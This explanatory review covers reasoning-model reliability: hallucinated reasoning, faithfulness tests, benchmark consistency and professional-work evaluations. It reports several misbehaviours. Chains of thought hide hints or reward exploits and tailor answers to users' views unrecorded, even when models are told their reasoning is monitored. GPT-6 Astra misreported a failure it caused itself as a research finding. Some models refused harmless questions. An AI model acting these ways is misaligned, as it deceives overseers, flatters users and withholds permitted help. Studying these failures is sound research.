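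The proofs don't show which view is right, because Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not how the model found it. A system that runs for days may also discard many failed attempts, so a correct proof is poor evidence of how often a single chain of thought is sound. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can check answers both during training and afterwards.

### Learned from patterns, but able to solve new problems

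Much of the argument comes from using "pattern matching" for two different claims. The first is that models learn how to reason from examples, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that models can't go beyond their examples. That held for a few models on the letter puzzles, but the new proofs show that it isn't true of all models.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) makes the second claim precise enough to test. If "2 + 3" and "4 + 1" have always led to the same result wherever both appear in a model's training data, a pattern matcher can substitute one for the other where only one of them appeared. Its coverage is everything it can reach through such substitutions, and it has no basis for answering anything else. Under this definition, a model that solves new problems may still be matching patterns, as long as the problems lie within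 its coverage. A small set of training puzzles gives very little coverage, while the training data of a leading model may give an enormous amount.

Users can't see where that coverage ends, so the paper's practical advice is sounder than the claim in its title. Zhao, Tan and colleagues recommend testing a system on tasks, lengths and formats that differ from the expected ones, and having experts check its reasoning in fields such as medicine and finance. Most questions in those fields have no automatic checker like Lean, so a fluent but wrong chain of thought can easily pass for a sound one.

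## What goes wrong inside the chain of thought?

Reasoning models invent facts and reason from them, and they draw conclusions that do not follow. They also repeat mistakes while appearing to check them, become confident without new evidence, and give answers that contradict their own working. These errors often lead to a wrong answer, but a model can reach the right answer through false steps. Rewarding only the final answer does little to remove those steps. A chain of thought may also omit what influenced the answer.

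### Five kinds of error

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. In one question, they asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced. RFC 3866 is about language tags in online directories, but R1 invented a title for it about email headers. R1 then reasoned from that title through several email standards and wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

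The same chain of thought shows unwarranted confidence. R1 described an imaginary search for the document and produced a supposed quotation from the official page, with an author, a date and the invented title. It then treated the quotation as confirmation, though the real page has a different title.

R1 made an invalid inference when asked why certain network devices must verify a message's checksum to stop attackers from forging a security code. The question's premise is false, because a checksum catches accidental damage and an attacker can recalculate it after altering the message. Forging the code requires a secret key. R1 wrote that altering the code without the key should make it invalid, but still concluded that verifying the checksum helps prevent forgery.

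In their comparison of training recipes, Yao and colleagues also found models repeating one flawed idea in slightly different words. DeepMath-Zero, asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, kept rewriting the same false quotation and never gave an answer. In another case, a distilled Qwen model decided that Freddie Keppard had founded a jazz group called the Red Hot Peppers, then named Fred Hager in its answer. (The group was Jelly Roll Morton's, although the paper lists Keppard as correct.)

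The table shows the share of wrong answers that had each of these two faults, as judged by another language model. Each cell lists SimpleQA first, then TriviaQA.

| Model | Reasoning training | Repeated flaw | Answer contradicts working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 5.6%, 5.8% | 1.0%, 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8%, 14.7% | 4.6%, 4.3% |
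| Distilled Qwen | Fine-tuning only | 9.7%, 17.9% | 1.0%, 1.7% |

Most wrong answers to these trivia questions therefore had neither fault, and missing knowledge probably caused many of them. Contradictions were much more prominent in Li and Ng's sample, where missing knowledge was a less likely cause because V3 had answered every question correctly.

### How false claims spread

Lu and colleagues counted errors by splitting each of R1's chains of thought into individual claims and checking them against the RFCs. For every false claim, they recorded whether R1 went on to accept, correct or reject it. GPT-4o-mini did the marking under human supervision. Some questions were sound, while others contained three false statements that the researchers had planted.

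| Average per chain of thought | Sound question, right answer | Sound question, wrong answer | Planted errors not all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.7% | 12.8% | 18.1% |
| Times R1 reviewed its own reasoning | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Phrases such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |

R1 reliably corrected all three planted errors for only 92 of 863 questions. In the chains where it failed, it accepted 26% of the planted errors and corrected or rejected the rest. But it produced about five false claims of its own per chain and accepted 56% of those. Lu and colleagues think R1 tended to agree with the question and invented facts to make the false premises fit.

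They also conclude that reviewing its reasoning strengthens a model's false beliefs, but the counts don't establish this. R1 reviewed its reasoning about 50% more often per claim when it went wrong, but it may have done so because it was unsure. The questions also differed. Among the sound questions, the ones R1 got wrong were lookups, such as what a document replaced, while the ones it got right were open "why" questions.

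An editing experiment provides more direct evidence that errors are hard to undo. Lu and colleagues took 40 chains containing false claims, inserted a correction before, at or after the first false claim, and had a model continue each chain. The model accepted 71.8% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of cases ended without the error. Earlier corrections had more effect. However, a 14-billion-parameter distilled model wrote the continuations, and it may have lacked knowledge that R1 would have used to recover.

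*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests that errors can persist because later steps attend to earlier false ones, a tendency found in faulty chains from a small distilled version of R1. Some chains also contained steps that wrongly revised correct ones.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured when a model becomes committed to its answer. They stopped a chain of thought after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. When Qwen3-1.7B answered a mathematics problem wrongly with thinking on, its commitment to the wrong answer built up gradually in 59% of cases and jumped suddenly in 24%. In 12%, the model was already likely to give that answer at the first step. Readers therefore often can't find a single step where the reasoning went wrong.

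Automatic detection is difficult too. Wang and colleagues describe a system with six separately trained graders for errors such as fabrication, faulty logic and inconsistency with the question. Lu and colleagues tested seven other methods, and the best was right 79% of the time. That method has the model answer the same question repeatedly and checks whether the answers agree in meaning, so it can miss a mistake the model makes every time.

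### Invented chemistry behind correct answers

Claims about molecules are unusually easy to check because a program can compare them with the molecule's structure. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* for four reasoning models on twelve tasks, such as designing a molecule from a description. They checked claims about functional groups, which are standard clusters of atoms such as carboxylic acids. They counted a claim as fabricated only if the group was absent from the question, the model's answer and, where there was one, the reference answer.

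All four models fabricated claims, and even the most accurate did so in about 14% of cases. The researchers then checked 16,107 responses from one model, Chem-R, at each stage of its training.

| Training stage | Fabricated share of claims |
|---|---|
| Original model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 34.7% |
| After supervised training on chemistry | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer | 22.6% |
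| After further reinforcement learning that also checked the claims | 4.3% |

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it did not directly penalize fabrication in the reasoning, and the fabrication rate barely changed. The reward did not cause the fabrication either, since the original model fabricated more than any later version.

The new reward withheld credit for a correct answer if the reasoning contained a fabrication. It also gave points for correct formatting, for avoiding errors of all kinds, and for true claims. A model that designs the right molecule, makes four true claims about its groups and gets nothing else wrong earns 0.1 for format, 0.4 for the answer, 0.4 for avoiding errors and 0.32 for the true claims, a total of 1.22. If it also invents one group, it loses the 0.4 for the answer and a little from the other components, so the total falls to about 0.74.

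Performance on the chemistry tasks did not get worse. This agrees with Li and Ng's result that checking each sentence against Wikipedia improved both truthfulness and performance in mathematics. But Li, Ren and colleagues did only one training run, and they used the same checker for the reward and the evaluation. A model trained against a checker might learn to phrase claims in ways the checker misses. The new model also wrote its complete answer in its chain of thought more often (22% of the time, up from 14%), perhaps so that later claims would match it.

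Before this extra training, the truthfulness of Chem-R's working was almost unrelated to whether its answer was right. It got 41% of 3,300 molecule-design questions exactly right, but the working for about 31% of those correct answers contained at least one fabricated claim. In one, the working mentioned nitrogen atoms, although the correct molecule had none. Most of the wrong answers came with no detected fabrication.

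To find out how this was possible, the researchers changed the names of functional groups and had Chem-R answer again. Among 669 questions it had originally answered correctly, changing the names in its chain of thought made 5.1% of the answers wrong, while changing them in the question made 41.3% wrong. Chem-R evidently relied much more on the question than on its own description of it.

The working still mattered. Replacing all of it with the working for another molecule changed about 30% of correct answers. Chem-R often drafted parts of a molecule in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. Among correct answers with such a draft, substituting a wrong structure made 11.4% wrong, while substituting wrong group names made 5.7% wrong. For the model trained with the new reward, the figures were 31.9% and 1.8%. The drafts seem to have served as rough notes, while the explanations around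 them had little effect.

### Testing whether the working is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. In the terms of *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information should pass from the question through the working to the answer. If some of it bypasses the working, a reader cannot see what determined the answer. The most common test adds a hint to the question:

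1. Ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

If a model switches its answer when given a hint on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 21 of those cases, its faithfulness rate is 70%. The rate excludes the other 70 questions. A model can also switch by chance, especially on multiple-choice questions. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.

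Yanda Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) that when hints in the prompt changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit such hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The overall rate was 69.7%. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double its earlier result. This does not show that R1 had become more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated.

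Models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints that described unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. The measured rate also depended on the grader. For the professor hint, it was 53.9% according to Claude Sonnet 4 and 97.3% according to a method that began by searching for key phrases. A phrase search can count a passing mention of the professor even if the model then justifies its answer on other grounds.

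People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, in a setting closer to everyday use. For example, a user might ask about a local vote on resettling refugees, with information about their politics either in their message or in emails returned by a software tool. When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it.

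All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the same information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails than when a summary stated those views directly. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often.

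Suppose half of a model's answers follow the user's views. If its chain of thought records the decision to do so in 80% of those cases, 10% of all its answers are tailored without any record, and if the rate drops to 40%, that share rises to 30%. Some answers may match the user's views by coincidence, since each question had only two sides, but the models followed those views at broadly similar rates in every condition.

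In another kind of test, Wang and colleagues explain, researchers cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the chain may not have affected the answer. But a capable model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, in which case the test would wrongly count its reasoning as unfaithful.

### What a reader can infer from the working

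Convincing reasoning is weak evidence that an answer is right, and weaker evidence of how the model found it. Du and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which the model stopped twice to check its work, and a reader can't tell from the wording which check mattered. The model first considered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its eventual correct answer did not change. Later it considered whether it had misplaced point A and found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

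Checks like the second seem to be the exception. Hu and colleagues describe research in which models' reviews of their own reasoning mostly confirmed what they had already written and rarely changed the answer. A model's remark that it has checked a result should therefore add little to a reader's confidence, unless the check contains a new calculation or a source the reader can verify.

A visible error is most likely to lead to a wrong answer when the answer depends on it and the model has no other way to reach that answer. R1, for example, had only the title it had invented from which to infer what RFC 3866 replaced. An error matters much less if the model can take what it needs from the question, as Chem-R usually could, or if it corrects the error later. The practical test is to fix the faulty step and see whether the conclusion would change.

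A model can reach a right answer through bad steps for the same reasons, or because two different procedures happen to give the same result, as in some of the letter puzzles. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which training models on deliberately corrupted chains of thought reduced their accuracy only a little. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the steps are correct, which matters if someone plans to reuse the explanation, for instance in a chemistry report.

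Du and colleagues trained language models to pick out the reasoning steps that had most changed the outcome. The models did fairly well when the final answer was wrong, but poorly when it was right.

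## How reliable are the strongest models on easy questions and in professional work?

The strongest models of late 2026 answer about 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, even on a test made up of questions that earlier models got wrong. They do less well when they have to answer the same question and close variants of it correctly every time. The best model tested on well-defined calculations in theoretical physics is about as accurate on them as on the easy questions. But when models produce a complete piece of professional work, it rarely meets the standard of an employer or client, often because of poor judgement rather than false facts.

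### Questions that take a person about a minute

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. Of these, 316 include an image. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The other 228 questions are text-only tasks such as reversing a string or sorting a list. The models could not search the web or run code.

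The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but call for the same skill. The researchers, who work at Google, built the families in four stages:

1. They wrote questions that each test one simple skill, and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.
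2. They wrote variants of each question, and kept only those that at least one of seven models failed.
3. They gave each original question to four people, who had pen and paper but no calculator. If fewer than three got it right, the researchers dropped the family. This cut 315 families to 251.
4. They checked the remaining families for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys, which left 136.

### Being right every time

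Each model answered each question six times. Single-try accuracy is the share of those answers that were right. The main score is stricter, because it estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in total.

The score for a single question is estimated from six answers, which contain 15 different sets of four. It is the share of those sets in which all four answers are right. If all six answers are right, the score is 100%. If five are right, 5 of the 15 sets leave out the wrong one, so the score is 33%. With four right it is 1/15, or about 7%, and with three or fewer it is zero. The score for a family is the product of the scores of its four questions. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% on that family but a consistency score of 33%.

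The table shows both scores for eight of the models at their highest tested effort settings. The last column gives the consistency score each model would have if every attempt had the same chance of success and errors were independent.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
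| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The first five models average 97% on a single try and 86% when all 16 tries must be right. If each try had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models were therefore much more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent.

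A model's errors on repeated tries need not be independent, because some questions are harder for it than others. One model might always answer the same 97 questions out of 100 correctly and always fail the other three. Another might have a 3% chance of failing each question on every try. Both have a single-try accuracy of 97%, but the first would answer 97% of the questions correctly on all 16 of 16 tries, while the second would do so for only about 61% of them.

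GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the first kind. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. It therefore failed about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time and answered almost all the others reliably. If those 11 questions belonged to ten or eleven different families, they would account for almost all of the shortfall in its consistency score, which was 92.4%. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed all six times, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

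A user who checks an answer by asking the same question again will catch an occasional slip but not an error the model makes every time. Rewording the question works better, because for the 12 most consistent models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. Asking a different company's model may help less than one would expect, because the models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Of the 108 answers to that question, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

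### What the choice of questions does to the scores

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, so these figures don't estimate how often a model fails on easy questions in general. If, for example, older models had failed one easy question in twenty and newer models never failed the other nineteen, a 3% error rate on the test would mean a 0.15% error rate on easy questions overall. The real proportion is unknown, and newer models may also fail some questions that the older ones got right. The researchers also made the test slightly harder by dropping one variant from each family, often the one that models found easiest.

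The selection matters less for comparisons among the newest models. The researchers finished collecting questions before 16 of the 18 models came out, so they did not choose questions to target those models' particular weaknesses.

People also make mistakes on these "easy" questions. On the original questions that stayed in the test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-try accuracy of the best models. The figure was 80.3% before the researchers removed the questions that people most often got wrong. Nearly all the human errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. The researchers did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so the study cannot show that people are more consistent than the models.

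People and models found different tasks difficult. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did worst at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

### Mostly errors of perception

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned the causes. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, it chose the same cause 84% of the time and attributed 72% of wrong answers to visual perception.

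In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the problem instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For instance, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed the condition that the answer depends on. Errors in simple text procedures were rarer and came mostly from the smallest models. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer. Yao and colleagues also found this in older reasoning models, as did Li and Ng.

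Longer thinking helped with text far more than with pictures. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. This fits the earlier finding that thinking helps when a model can work out the answer from what it has been given. If the model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong information.

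Refusals also lowered some scores for Anthropic's models, the only ones that refused any of these harmless questions. Counting Claude Opus 5.5's refusals as correct would raise its consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%, still well behind the leaders.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

Some of the same models are very accurate on problems that few people could attempt. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from physicists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer.

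Many of the problems adapt a published calculation. One starts from a paper on black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the corresponding result in four dimensions. A physicist would have to find the paper, change its equations, and write a program to solve them, taking care at the points where they break down. The physicist who set the problem had helped write the paper and still needed about a day.

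The researchers rewrote questions with algebraic answers so that each had a numerical answer that was hard to guess and easy to check. They kept problems that models could solve, which *Humanity's First Exam* discarded. Each model could write and run programs, and attempted the whole set once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
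| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. With web search, it failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution depends on a loose reading of the question, and none of the models found it.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. After consulting the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model's answers matched the corrected versions. Rechecking an answer key only where a model disagrees with it can raise that model's score but not lower it. But the errors here were real, so the higher score is fairer. When a model is right 98% of the time, the answer key can easily contain more errors than the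 model's answers do.

A single run on 50 problems leaves some uncertainty, because a model with a true accuracy of 93% would solve at least 49 of them about one time in eight. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's results with and without web search may also be due to chance.

The 98% on advanced physics problems is single-try accuracy, while the 86% from *Humanity's First Exam* counts only questions answered correctly 16 times, so the two figures don't show that models are better at advanced physics than at easy tasks such as counting mugs. GPT-6 Astra's single-try accuracy on the easy questions was 96.8%, almost the same as on the physics problems. How often it would solve the same physics problem 16 times in a row is unknown. The conditions also differed, since it had tools for the physics problems but not for the easy questions, which earlier models had failed.

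Some of the physics errors resemble the altered riddle. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used its starting values instead of those given in the question. It did not make this mistake without web search. On the black hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. GLM 5.3 also made an early sign error in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, which largely explains why it did worse with web search than without.

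### Epoch AI's own work

Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question worth asking and turned it into something that can be calculated. They report, from experience rather than measurement, that current models choose uninteresting problems and are poor at switching to a related one when the first is too hard.

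Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested six models on the kind of work its own staff do. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

A test of earlier models, published in October, shows how Epoch judges professional work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

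Epoch graded the models' submissions against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would still have rejected or revised every submission if a person had handed it in. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones.

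The most instructive failure was in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do, even though the limit it had set caused them. A reader who saw only the write-up could have believed the finding.

Other failures were errors of judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. They did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis. None of the failures in Hong and colleagues' summary is an invented fact, but there are too few examples to show how common each kind of error was.

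As in other tests, the choice of tasks affects the average. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and that step is now partly automated. Keeping the task would presumably have raised the scores. Results from eleven tasks at one research organisation are also weak evidence about other jobs.

### Meeting every requirement of a job

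Two broader tests also found that models can do part of a task well without completing it. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results from AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks that require models to search thousands of disorganised files and balance conflicting demands to produce complex work. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

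A score that requires everything to be right falls quickly as the number of requirements grows, for the same reason as the score for 16 right answers. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 about 3% of the time. A draft that missed about three of the 20 could still save a person a good deal of work, but someone would have to find the ones it missed.

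The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each model's work with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work matched or beat the professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best result when the index first appeared was 2.5%, so the top rate has risen about sixfold, and newer flagship models may well do better.

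Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and called it almost as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he accepts that its abilities are still uneven but writes that the unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Epoch's examples partly support this, since most of the failures were of judgement and interpretation. But simple errors and hallucinations still occur, though less often than before. The same model got about 6% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong, and it has one of the highest hallucination rates among the leading models on AA-Omniscience.

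### Invented citations in court

Hallucinations have had their most visible professional consequences in law. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. The list includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a citation to a case that does not exist. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

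The list tripled in less than ten months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that reviewed the list that month.

We can't calculate an error rate from this count, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and other litigants prepared with AI. The list can grow faster even while the error rate falls. For example, if they submitted 100,000 such filings in one year and 1% led to a decision about invented material, the list would grow by 1,000 cases. If they submitted 400,000 the next year and the rate fell to 0.5%, it would grow by 2,000.

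The count also depends on people, because a case reaches the list only if a model invents something, the person filing the document fails to remove it, someone notices, and the court writes about it. More careful checking by judges would lengthen the list even if the filings stayed the same. Charlotin notes that the list does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up sources before answering. GPT-5.2 with web search had higher rates on HalluHard in both law and medicine, probably in part because HalluHard has strict rules on sources.

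The court list probably misses many citations to real cases that do not support the argument, because these are harder to spot than citations to invented cases.
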